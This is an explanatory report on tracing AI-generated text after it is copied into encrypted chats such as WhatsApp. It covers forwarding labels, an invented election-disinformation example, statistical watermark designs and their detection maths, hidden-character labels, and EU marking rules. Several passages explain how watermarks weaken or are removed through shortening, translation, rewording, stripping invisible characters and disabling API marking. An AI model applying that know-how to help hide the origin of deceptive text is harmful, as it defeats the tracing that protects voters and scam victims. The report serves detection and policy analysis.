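# Tracing AI-generated text after it spreads through encrypted messaging

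## What information is lost when AI-written text enters an encrypted chat?

Tracing AI-generated text through encrypted messaging means working out where a message came from after someone has copied it from a chatbot into an app such as WhatsApp or Signal. The question comes up with election rumours, scams and false health advice, which can pass through many private groups before a journalist or an official sees a copy. Tracing is hard because people can copy, shorten and translate text in seconds, and each change can remove a clue to its author. It is also hard because the apps encrypt messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them, and WhatsApp alone reports three billion users.

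A text's provenance is what anyone knows about its history. For a chat message, that history has three parts. The origin is the person or AI model that composed the words. The first sender is the account that first put them into the messaging network. The path is the chain of forwards that brought them to a given recipient, and any estimate of how far they spread has to start there.

Lawmakers have tended to assume that a message has a single originator. India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to identify the "first originator of the information" when they receive a valid order. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) objected in *Outside Looking In*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that the idea of an originator is ambiguous. AI-written text adds to the ambiguity, because the originator might be the model, the user who prompted it, or whoever first pasted the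 answer into a group.

### Who can see what

Kamara and colleagues define a messaging app as end-to-end encrypted when only the sender and the authorised recipients know the keys that scramble and unscramble the messages. The sender's phone scrambles the message before sending it, the company's servers pass on the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it. WhatsApp changes the keys with every message, according to its *About end-to-end encryption*.

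*SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, splits the guarantee of end-to-end encryption into three properties. Confidentiality means that the content looks like random noise to the company carrying the message. Integrity means that the recipient can tell if anybody altered the message on the way. Authentication means that the two ends can confirm each other's identity. None of these properties shows who wrote the text. A recipient can be certain that a message came unaltered from a friend's phone without knowing whether the friend wrote it, found it on a website or got it from a chatbot. The recipient also can't prove to an outsider what the friend sent. WhatsApp and Signal use the same protocol, and Kamara and colleagues note that this deniability is one of its privacy features.

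Encryption hides the words of a message but leaves much of the traffic visible. In most widely used services, the provider can see who is sending to whom because its server has to deliver the message. As an example, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Thinking about traceability* (2021) that WhatsApp might learn that he texted 500 people last month, but should not learn that any of those texts made fun of the Swedish king.

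WhatsApp says it keeps no logs of who everyone is messaging, though it can see who is messaging whom once it has identified a case of abuse. It also knows each group's name, description, picture and members' phone numbers. It can read messages when a user reports someone. According to its page *How to block and report someone*, the app sends WhatsApp the last five messages from the reported sender or group, with the time and type of each message.

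This is the company's own account, and plaintiffs dispute it in court. Texas has sued, alleging that WhatsApp keeps access to messages it markets as private. A spokesperson for Meta, which owns WhatsApp, called the allegation false, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections*. In August 2026, Meta asked a federal judge to permanently dismiss a separate class action, according to MLex's *Meta says US WhatsApp privacy suit still fails to show access* (2026).

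The AI company sees the text when it is generated but not where it goes afterward. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, conversations stay on a user's account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already cut their link to the account or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. It may hold "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. A record of the prompt and the answer may therefore exist for years or for about a month.

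To use that record, the company needs a copy of the text as it circulated. On public platforms, it can find one itself. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* shows that OpenAI matched six posts on X, from six different accounts, to a batch of comments generated by one ChatGPT account. When the text is in an encrypted chat, someone has to supply it, or at least a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to generate and translate messages to victims on WhatsApp and Telegram. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Each company had information the other lacked, but OpenAI does not say what the lead contained.

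Sometimes there is no readable record of the AI-written text. Meta receives the messages that users send to Meta AI in an ordinary WhatsApp chat. But WhatsApp's Writing Help tool rewrites a draft inside the chat without Meta or WhatsApp reading the draft or the suggestions, according to WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025). In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta makes a similar promise for whole conversations, saying that its Incognito Chat saves nothing and runs in an environment the company cannot see into. A model run on a user's own computer also leaves no company log.

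Outside researchers mostly study groups that anyone can join. For *Don’t Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) collected about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups on Brazilian politics. Such groups are the most open part of the network, and a message that reaches one from a private chat comes without its earlier history.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
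| AI company | Prompt, answer, account and time, if it keeps a readable log | Where the text goes after the user copies it |
| Sender | The text, where they got it, the chats they put it in | What recipients do with it later |
| Recipients | The text, the account that sent it to them, any forwarding label | Earlier senders, and who or what composed it |
| Messaging company | Group membership; who messages whom in abuse cases; messages that users report | The words of other messages, and whether a message is a forward |
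| Outside researcher | Public groups, and whatever members of private ones hand over | Other private chats |

### Forwarding and copying

WhatsApp users can pass on a text in two ways, which leave different traces. If they press the forward arrow, their phone sends the same words with a mark attached. The recipient sees a "Forwarded" label, which becomes "Forwarded many times" after a chain of five or more chats, according to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*. This mark is readable only on the phones. EFF explains that a forward and a new message look the same on the server.

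If someone copies and pastes the text instead of forwarding it, even the "forwarded" label disappears. Popular Science's *How to get rid of the ‘forwarded’ label on WhatsApp* recommends copying for this reason. The app treats the pasted text as newly typed, and any count of forwards restarts from zero.

In *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*, Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh describe a way for a messaging company to learn who first sent a message that a user reports. They concede that if someone retypes a message instead of forwarding it, the system will treat it as new. The system can therefore identify the person who first sent the forwarded copy, "not its real-world author".

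In an encrypted chat, text offers less to trace than a picture does. A photograph is a file that can hold a date, a camera model or a record of edits, though apps often strip these out. A pasted paragraph has no file to hold such details. Pictures can also leave a trace on the server. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2020) described how WhatsApp's server handles an attachment as a chunk of data of a particular size and, without knowing what is in it, can estimate how often users forward it. Users can defeat this too, since saving a picture and uploading it again may produce a slightly different file, as Green points out. With pasted text, the server has no stored file whose forwards it could count.

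### An example: the polling-hours notice

An invented case shows the losses one at a time. Anita asks a chatbot for an official-sounding notice falsely saying that polling stations in her city will close two hours early. The chatbot writes the notice in English, using 260 tokens (the words or parts of words in which a language model writes). The record is at its best at this point, because the AI company's log contains Anita's account, her request, the exact words and the time. Nobody has sent the notice yet, so there is no first sender and no forwarding path.

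Anita copies the notice and pastes it into a neighbourhood WhatsApp group, which keeps the wording intact. If the chatbot's maker uses a text watermark, a statistical pattern in the word choices that is detectable with a secret key, the watermark is copied too. But the pasted text no longer has any link to the chatbot account. Members of the group see the notice and Anita's number, and can't tell whether she wrote it herself, copied it from the election office, or used a chatbot. WhatsApp's server relays the message in encrypted form, so it can't read the text.

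Bilal, a member of the group, finds the notice too long. He copies it, cuts it to 120 tokens and pastes the result into a second group. Fewer than half of the chatbot's tokens remain, and Anita's number is gone. The second group sees no sender before Bilal. The AI company could still find the surviving phrases in its log if somebody gave it a copy, but it has no reason to look before then.

Chitra, in the second group, translates the short version into Hindi and posts it in a third. The translation makes the same claim but contains none of the English wording, so a search for matching phrases won't find it. The text's origin is also harder to state. If Chitra translated by hand, a person chose every word of the Hindi, although the falsehood came from Anita's request and the chatbot's draft. If she used a second chatbot, one model wrote the notice and another wrote the Hindi. The second chatbot's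 company may then have a log containing both the English and the Hindi, which could be the only record linking them outside Chitra's phone.

A member of the third group then forwards Chitra's message to another chat, and it reaches Dev after six forwards in a row. The Hindi text is unchanged. Dev sees the "Forwarded many times" label and the sixth forwarder's phone number. The label reflects only forwards of the Hindi message and doesn't account for the two English versions that came before it.

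Dev could try to trace the message by asking each person in the chain who sent it to them, which they can reveal without breaking any encryption. Green doubts that this gets far in practice, because some people refuse to help and others have deleted the message or lost the phone. If each of the six forwarders had a 70% chance of still having the message and being willing to talk, Dev could trace the whole chain about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). Even then, he would only get back to Chitra. The scheme that Peale and colleagues propose would identify her without the forwarders' help, but it would also stop there. To go further, Dev would need Chitra to name Bilal and Bilal to name Anita.

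Answering one of the three questions therefore does little to answer the other two. If the AI company finds the 260-token notice in its log, it knows where the text came from and which account asked for it. But Anita might have emailed the notice to a cousin who pasted it into the chat, and the log would look the same. If investigators establish that Anita's account posted first, they still can't tell whether she or a chatbot wrote the notice. A complete list of the six forwarders wouldn't show who or what wrote the notice or who posted it first. It would also cover only one branch, since other members of each group may have forwarded the message elsewhere.

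### How to read a test for AI-written text

Dev, or a fact-checker he asks, may have only the Hindi text to work with. Their only option is then to test it for a watermark or an AI-like style. Such a test can only give evidence about the text's origin, and two numbers describe how good it is. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake.

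If a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 messages and people wrote the other 900, a test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 90 of the chatbot's messages and 45 of the people's. A third of those 135 flags would be wrong. If the chatbot wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the same test would flag 9 of its messages and about 50 of the people's, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong.

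## How does a text watermark work?

A watermark test can have a far lower false positive rate than the 5% assumed above. The AI company chooses the pattern it plants, so a tester can calculate how often that pattern would appear by chance.

The pattern depends on how language models generate text. A model produces one token at a time. For each one, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

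A language model can often choose between several suitable next tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". A random number determines which suitable word is used, and either would serve the reader equally well. A long answer contains many such choices, and watermarking makes them in a way that someone with the key can check later.

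The main designs all start by using a hash function to combine a secret key with the last few tokens into a number, called the seed. The seed looks random, but the same key and tokens always give the same seed. A tester who has the key and a copy of the text can therefore recreate every seed without the model or the prompt. The designs differ in how they use the seed to choose the next token.

### Green and red lists

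Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the seed to favour some tokens over others. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It runs the model as usual to get the logits.
2. It calculates the seed from the preceding token or tokens.
3. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
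4. It adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token, then converts the logits into probabilities and draws.

The split changes at every step, so no word is green everywhere. "Grey" might be green after "cold and" but red after "wet but". A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance and only "grey" is green, the bonus raises the chance of "grey" to 88%.

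A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens. If the two lists are the same size, a person writing without the key picks a red token about half the time, so a text of even modest length with no red tokens is very unlikely to be human. But the ban would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The bonus avoids this. If "Obama" has a 99.9% chance and is red, its chance falls only to 99.3%, even when every alternative is green.

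### How much text the test needs

To test a text, the software recreates each split and counts the green tokens. It then compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens in the text, T is the number of tokens tested, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In unmarked text, the expected number of green tokens is γT. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually is from γT. So z is how many standard deviations the green count is above the expected number. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen by chance to about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

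Suppose that a quarter of the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.25) and that a watermarked chatbot picks green tokens 45% of the time. In a text of 200 tokens, 90 are green, compared with 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is about 6.5, well above the threshold. In a text of 40 tokens, 18 are green, compared with 10 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 2.7, so z is only about 2.9, and the test misses the text even though its watermark is just as strong.

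| Tokens (T) | Green by chance | Green at 45% (G) | z | Above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 18 | 2.9 | No |
| 80 | 20 | 36 | 4.1 | Yes, barely |
| 120 | 30 | 54 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 260 | 65 | 117 | 7.4 | Yes |

At a fixed green rate, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as much text. At 45% green, z reaches 4 at 75 tokens. Anita's 260-token polling notice would easily exceed that if she pasted it unchanged, but many chat messages are shorter than 75 tokens.

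Lowering the threshold would catch more short messages but also cause more false alarms. By an exact calculation, about 1 in 215 unmarked texts of 40 tokens would have 18 or more green tokens. A fact-checker who used 18 as the cutoff would wrongly flag more than 4,000 of every million human-written messages of that length. The formula is also less accurate for short texts. At 40 tokens, an unmarked message has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of reaching a score of 4, several times the chance the formula implies.

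The alternative is to strengthen the watermark with a larger bonus, which produces more green tokens but can also push the model into odd wording. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of 36 tokens are green, compared with 9 expected by chance, which gives a z of 7.4. The group tested several settings on about 500 texts each, all roughly 200 tokens long, from a small model, OPT-1.3B. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, the test caught 99.4% of the marked texts with a bonus of 2 and 72.9% with a bonus of 1. Neither setting produced a false positive.

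Repetition can also mislead the test. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" ten times gets ten green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. This matters for chain messages, which often repeat a slogan or a name.

### Why names, dates and quotations carry little signal

A watermark can only work where the model has more than one suitable choice of word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right next word is "Mathematica", and Anthropic notes that the watermark has nothing to act on there. The same is true of a well-known quotation or the second half of a famous name. A person and a chatbot would write the same words, so no one can tell from those words which of them wrote them.

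The technical term for this openness is entropy. It is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one token is nearly certain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a version they call spike entropy:

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ)

In this formula, pₖ is the probability of the k-th token in the vocabulary, Σ means a sum over all tokens in the vocabulary, and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. The group proved that the expected number of green tokens is at least a fixed multiple of T × S. When half the vocabulary is green and the bonus is 2, the multiple is about 0.88. Their 200-token texts had an average S of 0.807, which guarantees an average of at least about 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5.

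Scores varied widely between texts. A passage about the Bee Gees scored 12.7, while a hockey report full of game scores and timestamps scored 2.4. Another text, which continued a sportsman's quotation that the model had apparently memorised, scored −1.1, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than chance predicts. When the researchers left out the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the test detected the watermark in all the rest.

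Anita's notice falls between these cases. Her request fixes the city, the date and the closing time, and official notices are full of stock phrases, so only the remaining wording can carry the watermark. If these constraints lowered the green rate from 45% to 35%, the 260-token notice would score 3.7, too low for the test to detect the watermark.

Newer models may also leave less room for a watermark. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that larger, more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token. The 99.4% result for a small 2022 model is therefore a poor guide to the result for a current chatbot with the same settings.

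### Aaronson's proposal: replace the randomness

The green-list bonus changes the model's odds, so it can affect the writing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, proposed leaving the odds alone and replacing only the source of randomness. He explained in his 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, that the software would choose tokens using numbers that look random to anyone without the key.

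Anthropic compares text watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players can't tell the difference, but someone who later saw the full list of moves could check it against pi.

When several tokens are equally likely, the software picks the one with the highest keyed number. If their probabilities differ, it has to give the more likely ones a better chance. Aaronson's method for this, which he calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*, gives each candidate a keyed number r between 0 and 1. The software raises r to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and picks the candidate with the largest result.

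For example, suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and draws an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and draws 0.8. The results are 0.31 and 0.57, so "grey" wins. Over many draws, "overcast" still wins 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winning word tends to have a high r, and a tester looks for this pattern. As *MirrorMark* (2026) explains, the r values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text and lean towards 1 in marked text.

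OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype. Aaronson said a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for "a reasonable signal", which would rule out most short messages. He also proved an upper limit, which depends on the average entropy, on the number of tokens the test needs.

OpenAI could instead have stored every answer and searched the records for a match. Aaronson objected that replying to such searches might reveal how other people were using the chatbot. He also argued that a match means little when the text is so predictable that anyone might have produced it, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

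One drawback of his scheme is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, whereas ordinary chatbots vary their wording when a user asks again.

### SynthID-Text: a tournament between words

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for the Gemini chatbot and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, keeps some of that variety. It makes candidate tokens compete in a knockout tournament. The software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens, then uses it to give every possible token a 0 or a 1 for each round. Dathathri and colleagues call these numbers g-values.

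A tournament with three rounds starts with eight candidates, which the software draws from the model's usual probabilities. The same word can appear more than once. Suppose that, after "cold and", it draws "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "windy" once, and pairs them at random:

- **Round 1.** "Grey" and "windy" have a 1 and "overcast" has a 0. "Grey" beats "overcast" in two of the pairs. "Overcast" meets itself in another and goes through. "Grey" ties with "windy" in the last, and a random draw sends "windy" through.
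- **Round 2.** The g-values are new, and only "overcast" has a 1. It beats one "grey". The other "grey" ties with "windy" and wins the draw.
- **Round 3.** "Grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, so the software writes "grey".

The winner's g-values are 1, 0 and 1. A tester can recalculate them from the text and the key, then average the g-values of every token across all rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text, where each value is effectively a coin flip, and higher for marked text, because a g-value of 1 helps a token win.

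Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Running them all in full would take about a billion candidates for every token, but the software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule that each round multiplies a token's probability by 1 + g − s, where g is the token's own value and s is the combined probability of all tokens whose value is 1.

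The tournament doesn't favour any word overall. Suppose "overcast" has a 60% chance and "grey" has 40%. If only "grey" has a 1, the chance of "overcast" falls to 36%. If only "overcast" has a 1, its chance rises to 84%. If both have the same number, it stays at 60%. The four possible combinations are equally likely, so the average is 60%. Each choice depends heavily on the key, but across many seeds "overcast" turns up as often as it would without the tournament.

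#### The test on Gemini users

To check whether users noticed any difference, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

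This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers noticeably worse. It also adds little processing time. On one model, 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds. But the live test measured only user satisfaction, not how reliably anyone could find the watermark in a message afterward.

The detection results come from separate experiments on smaller models. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) cites one that used 400-token texts and a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. SynthID-Text caught 85% of marked texts, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. The test therefore missed about one marked text in seven, even though the texts were longer than Anita's original notice. Its false positive rate was also more than 300 times the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues aim for with their threshold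 of 4.

#### Why more rounds can make detection worse

Omidi and colleagues' mathematical analysis of the tournament builds partly on a formula for the average g-value that one round produces in marked text, which is (3 − C)/4. C is the chance that two candidates drawn at random are the same word. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" 50% each, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. If one word has a 99% chance, C is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, almost the same as in unmarked text. Predictable passages therefore weaken SynthID-Text much as they weaken green lists.

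The formula also helps explain the later rounds. Each round eliminates candidates, so the survivors are increasingly likely to all be copies of one word. Once only copies of "grey" remain, the winner is certain, and further g-values for "grey" are just coin flips.

If the tester takes a plain average of all the g-values, these coin flips dilute the useful evidence from the early rounds. Omidi and colleagues proved that, as a company adds rounds, the share of marked texts that the test catches rises to a peak and then declines. With enough rounds, that share falls to the false positive rate, and the test is no better than guessing. They also used this weakness to develop a way to remove the watermark.

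A more elaborate method, the Bayesian score, uses all the g-values to estimate the probability that the text is marked. It can largely ignore rounds that carry no information. The researchers proved that its detection rate never falls as rounds increase, though it does level off. The Bayesian score takes more computing power, and the tester first has to fit it to examples of marked and unmarked text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, a weighted average that counts later rounds less. Two testers with the same key and message could therefore disagree if they used different scores.

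The analysis also shows that, among schemes that give each token a 0 or a 1, detection is best when the two values are equally likely, which is the default in Google's SynthID-Text.

Length matters here, as it does for green lists. With 30 rounds, a plain average and a 1% false positive rate, Omidi and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 0.515 for 200 tokens and 0.534 for 40. The 40-token text therefore needs a pattern more than twice as strong to count as marked.

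### Each key works for one provider

The key determines which tokens are green or which get a 1. Suppose a fact-checker tests Anita's notice with a key from a company that didn't make her chatbot. That key splits the vocabulary at each token in a way unrelated to her chatbot's choices. About a quarter of the tokens will be green, and z will be close to zero, as it would be if she had written the notice herself.

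Anthropic says its key can only help determine whether Claude was likely involved in producing a text. A negative result doesn't mean that a person wrote the text, because another company's model might have written it, or the passage might be too short or too predictable to test.

A fact-checker who doesn't know which chatbot to suspect would have to try every provider's key, and each attempt adds to the chance of a false alarm. With ten keys and a 1% false positive rate for each, about 10% of human-written messages would match at least one. The fact-checker would need a stricter threshold for each key, and would then miss more short watermarked messages.

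A match also reveals less than a company log would. Anthropic says its watermark carries nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes other schemes that use more than two colours to encode a hidden message, such as a cryptographic signature. A company could in principle use such a scheme to record an account number, though the account holder may not be the first person to send the text.

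### Signed labels and hidden characters

AI companies can also attach a signed label to a file. The best-known standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software collects statements about where the file came from, signs them digitally, and packages them with the signature in a "manifest". Anyone can then check the signature.

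Pasted text has no file to hold a manifest, so when Anita copies the text of her notice, the label isn't copied with it. Puccetti concludes that signed metadata is fully reliable against forgery but easy to remove. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository for formats, such as text, that have no place for it. The recipient of a pasted message would then need a way to find the right entry.

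More recent versions of C2PA offer a way around this by hiding the manifest among the text's characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally tell software how to display the character before them. A program called *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* encodes the whole manifest in these characters, and its developers say they remain after copying and pasting. According to a document from the Unicode Consortium, the method breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors.

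Unlike a statistical watermark, hidden characters can mark text of any length, however predictable, including text that a person wrote. They also carry an exact message, whereas a statistical watermark gives only a probability. But they are fragile. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that copying and reformatting often remove invisible characters, so the claim that they persist is probably true only in some apps. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes Unicode marks as easy to strip by reformatting or normalising the text.

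Anita could remove hidden characters without changing any visible words, either by retyping her notice or by running it through a tool that deletes them. A statistical watermark would survive both because it consists of the words themselves, so she would have to change the wording to weaken it.

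## Which AI companies mark their text, and who can check it?

Whether Anita's notice has a watermark depends on which chatbot she used and sometimes on where she used it. By early December 2026, Anthropic was watermarking text from Claude worldwide. OpenAI had announced a watermark only for ChatGPT users in the European Union. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral had promised to mark text under the same EU rules. Dev, as an ordinary recipient, can't run Anthropic's or OpenAI's text detector, because both companies limit access to organisations they approve.

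### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a generative AI system in the EU to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This applies to text, images, audio and video, wherever the company is based. Authorities can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

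The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of independent experts and published on 10 June, sets out measures that a company can adopt to show that it complies with the article. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that its own approach is adequate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain which systems and outputs the Commission thinks the article covers. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

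Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, a deadline that has only just passed. Companies don't have to go back and mark text generated before August. Old chain messages can circulate for years, and a missing watermark in one is not evidence that a person wrote it.

For most files, the Code requires two marks, a signed label and a watermark. Free-form text, which the Code defines as a raw sequence of characters, such as chat text, can't carry a label, so the Code requires only a watermark. Companies must test their marks against word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation, but the Code sets no minimum detection rate.

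The rules deal only with the first of the three questions about a message, its origin. The European Commission says the marking duty concerns how content was created, not who created it, and that companies should not process information about the creator to meet it. A watermark that recorded Anita's account number would contradict that guidance.

### Which messages the rules leave out

Under the Code, companies don't have to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues chose that limit because they judged that current techniques offer at least basic reliability at that length, and they expect the limit to fall as techniques improve.

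In English, 200 tokens is about 150 words. The figure for Hindi depends heavily on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and many tokenisers break Hindi words into more pieces than English words. At an average of two tokens per Hindi word, 200 tokens is 100 words, but at four it is only 50. The Code doesn't specify a tokeniser, so the same Hindi paragraph could be above the limit for one company and below it for another. Extra tokens don't necessarily make the watermark easier to find, because the first piece of a word often largely determines the rest.

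The Commission's guidelines also exclude short outputs, but their exclusion is much narrower, covering things like single words, image captions and button labels. A chatbot's 100-token message is longer than any of these, so the guidelines appear to include it in the marking duty, while the Code doesn't require a watermark for it. In practice the Code's limit is likely to matter more, because authorities will mainly check whether signatories have followed the Code.

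Translation is the other large gap, because the guidelines list it alongside spelling correction as a minor change that needs no mark. Summaries need a mark, and so does paraphrasing that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

| What the chatbot produces | Watermark required of a signatory? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new notice of 260 tokens | Yes | New text above the limit |
| A new notice of 120 tokens | No | Below 200 tokens |
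| A 250-token summary of an article | Yes | A summary counts as new content |
| A 120-token summary of the notice | No | Below 200 tokens |
| A Hindi translation of any length | No | Translations are exempt |
| The user's own text with the spelling corrected | No | Standard editing |

Of the three versions in the polling-hours example, only Anita's original would need a watermark. Bilal's version would be too short to need one, even if he had asked a chatbot to shorten it. Chitra's Hindi version, which reaches Dev after six forwards, wouldn't need one because it is a translation.

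The Act doesn't require Anita to tell the group that she used a chatbot, either. Another part of Article 50 requires professional users to disclose some AI-written text, but exempts people using AI for purely personal purposes. Other laws, such as election law, may apply to her false notice.

### Anthropic marks text worldwide

Anthropic goes further than the Code in several ways. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that watermark their text, from the old Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2. The watermark applies in Claude's own apps and when other companies use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. If a shop built a WhatsApp assistant on one of these models, its answers would normally carry the watermark.

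The watermark in six of the older models may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, which control how readily the model picks less likely tokens. At a very low temperature, for example, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, which leaves few choices for the watermark to influence.

Anthropic says it applies the watermark in every country because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. It also marks translations, because it says Claude chooses every word of them, so a mark can appear on a text that a person first wrote in another language. If Chitra had used Claude, her Hindi version would carry a watermark that EU law doesn't require. But the notice is only around 120 tokens long in English, so a detector might well miss the mark in the translation.

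### OpenAI starts with the EU

In August, OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI published its plan for text on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI said it would add a watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, for EU users over the following weeks. The watermark is off by default in the API, the interface that lets developers' own software use OpenAI's models, but developers anywhere can turn it on for some models.

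If Anita used ChatGPT in Delhi, her notice would therefore have no watermark by default. A scammer who used OpenAI's models through the API could leave the watermark off. The API option is more useful to businesses that want to show they are open about using AI, and fact-checkers rarely need to trace their messages.

OpenAI's method, textGrain, works through the model's choice of words, like the other statistical watermarks, and adds no hidden characters. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less freedom in its wording. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures to support this.

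These results suggest that the Code's length limit is reasonable for today's technology. At 200 tokens, the detector misses about one in five marked psychology passages, even when they are unedited. Its results on mathematics are weaker, which shows that a limit based on length alone leaves out important differences between subjects.

### What the other companies have promised

The European Commission keeps a public list of companies that have signed the Code. By 18 November, 103 companies had signed the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The law still applies to them if they offer chatbots in the EU, but they have to show by other means that they comply.

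Signing the Code commits a company to marking its text but doesn't show which of its products already do so. A fact-checker therefore shouldn't assume from the signature alone that text from a given Google, Meta, Microsoft or Mistral chatbot has a watermark. Google at least has the technology, since it tested SynthID-Text on Gemini users before the law took effect. For Microsoft, the answer also depends on whose model it is offering. The Code allows a company to rely on a mark that the model's developer has added. Claude models carry Anthropic's watermark on Microsoft's cloud service for developers, Foundry, and OpenAI says it is working with cloud partners to extend its own watermark to their services.

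### Meta AI inside WhatsApp

WhatsApp is a special case because Meta runs both the messenger and an AI model inside it. Meta's signature doesn't show whether Meta AI's answers there carry a watermark, but encryption wouldn't stop the company from adding one. The software would add it while the model was writing, before the user sent the text. This could work even for Writing Help and Incognito Chat, which run where Meta says it can't read the text, because no one at the company needs to see the words for the software to watermark them.

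The Code would often not require Writing Help to mark its text. Writing Help can change the tone of a draft, which probably goes beyond standard editing, since the Commission draws the line at changes that affect a text's "meaning, style or intent". But the requirement would apply only if the rewritten message reached 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, and many requests to a writing assistant in a chat app will involve much shorter messages.

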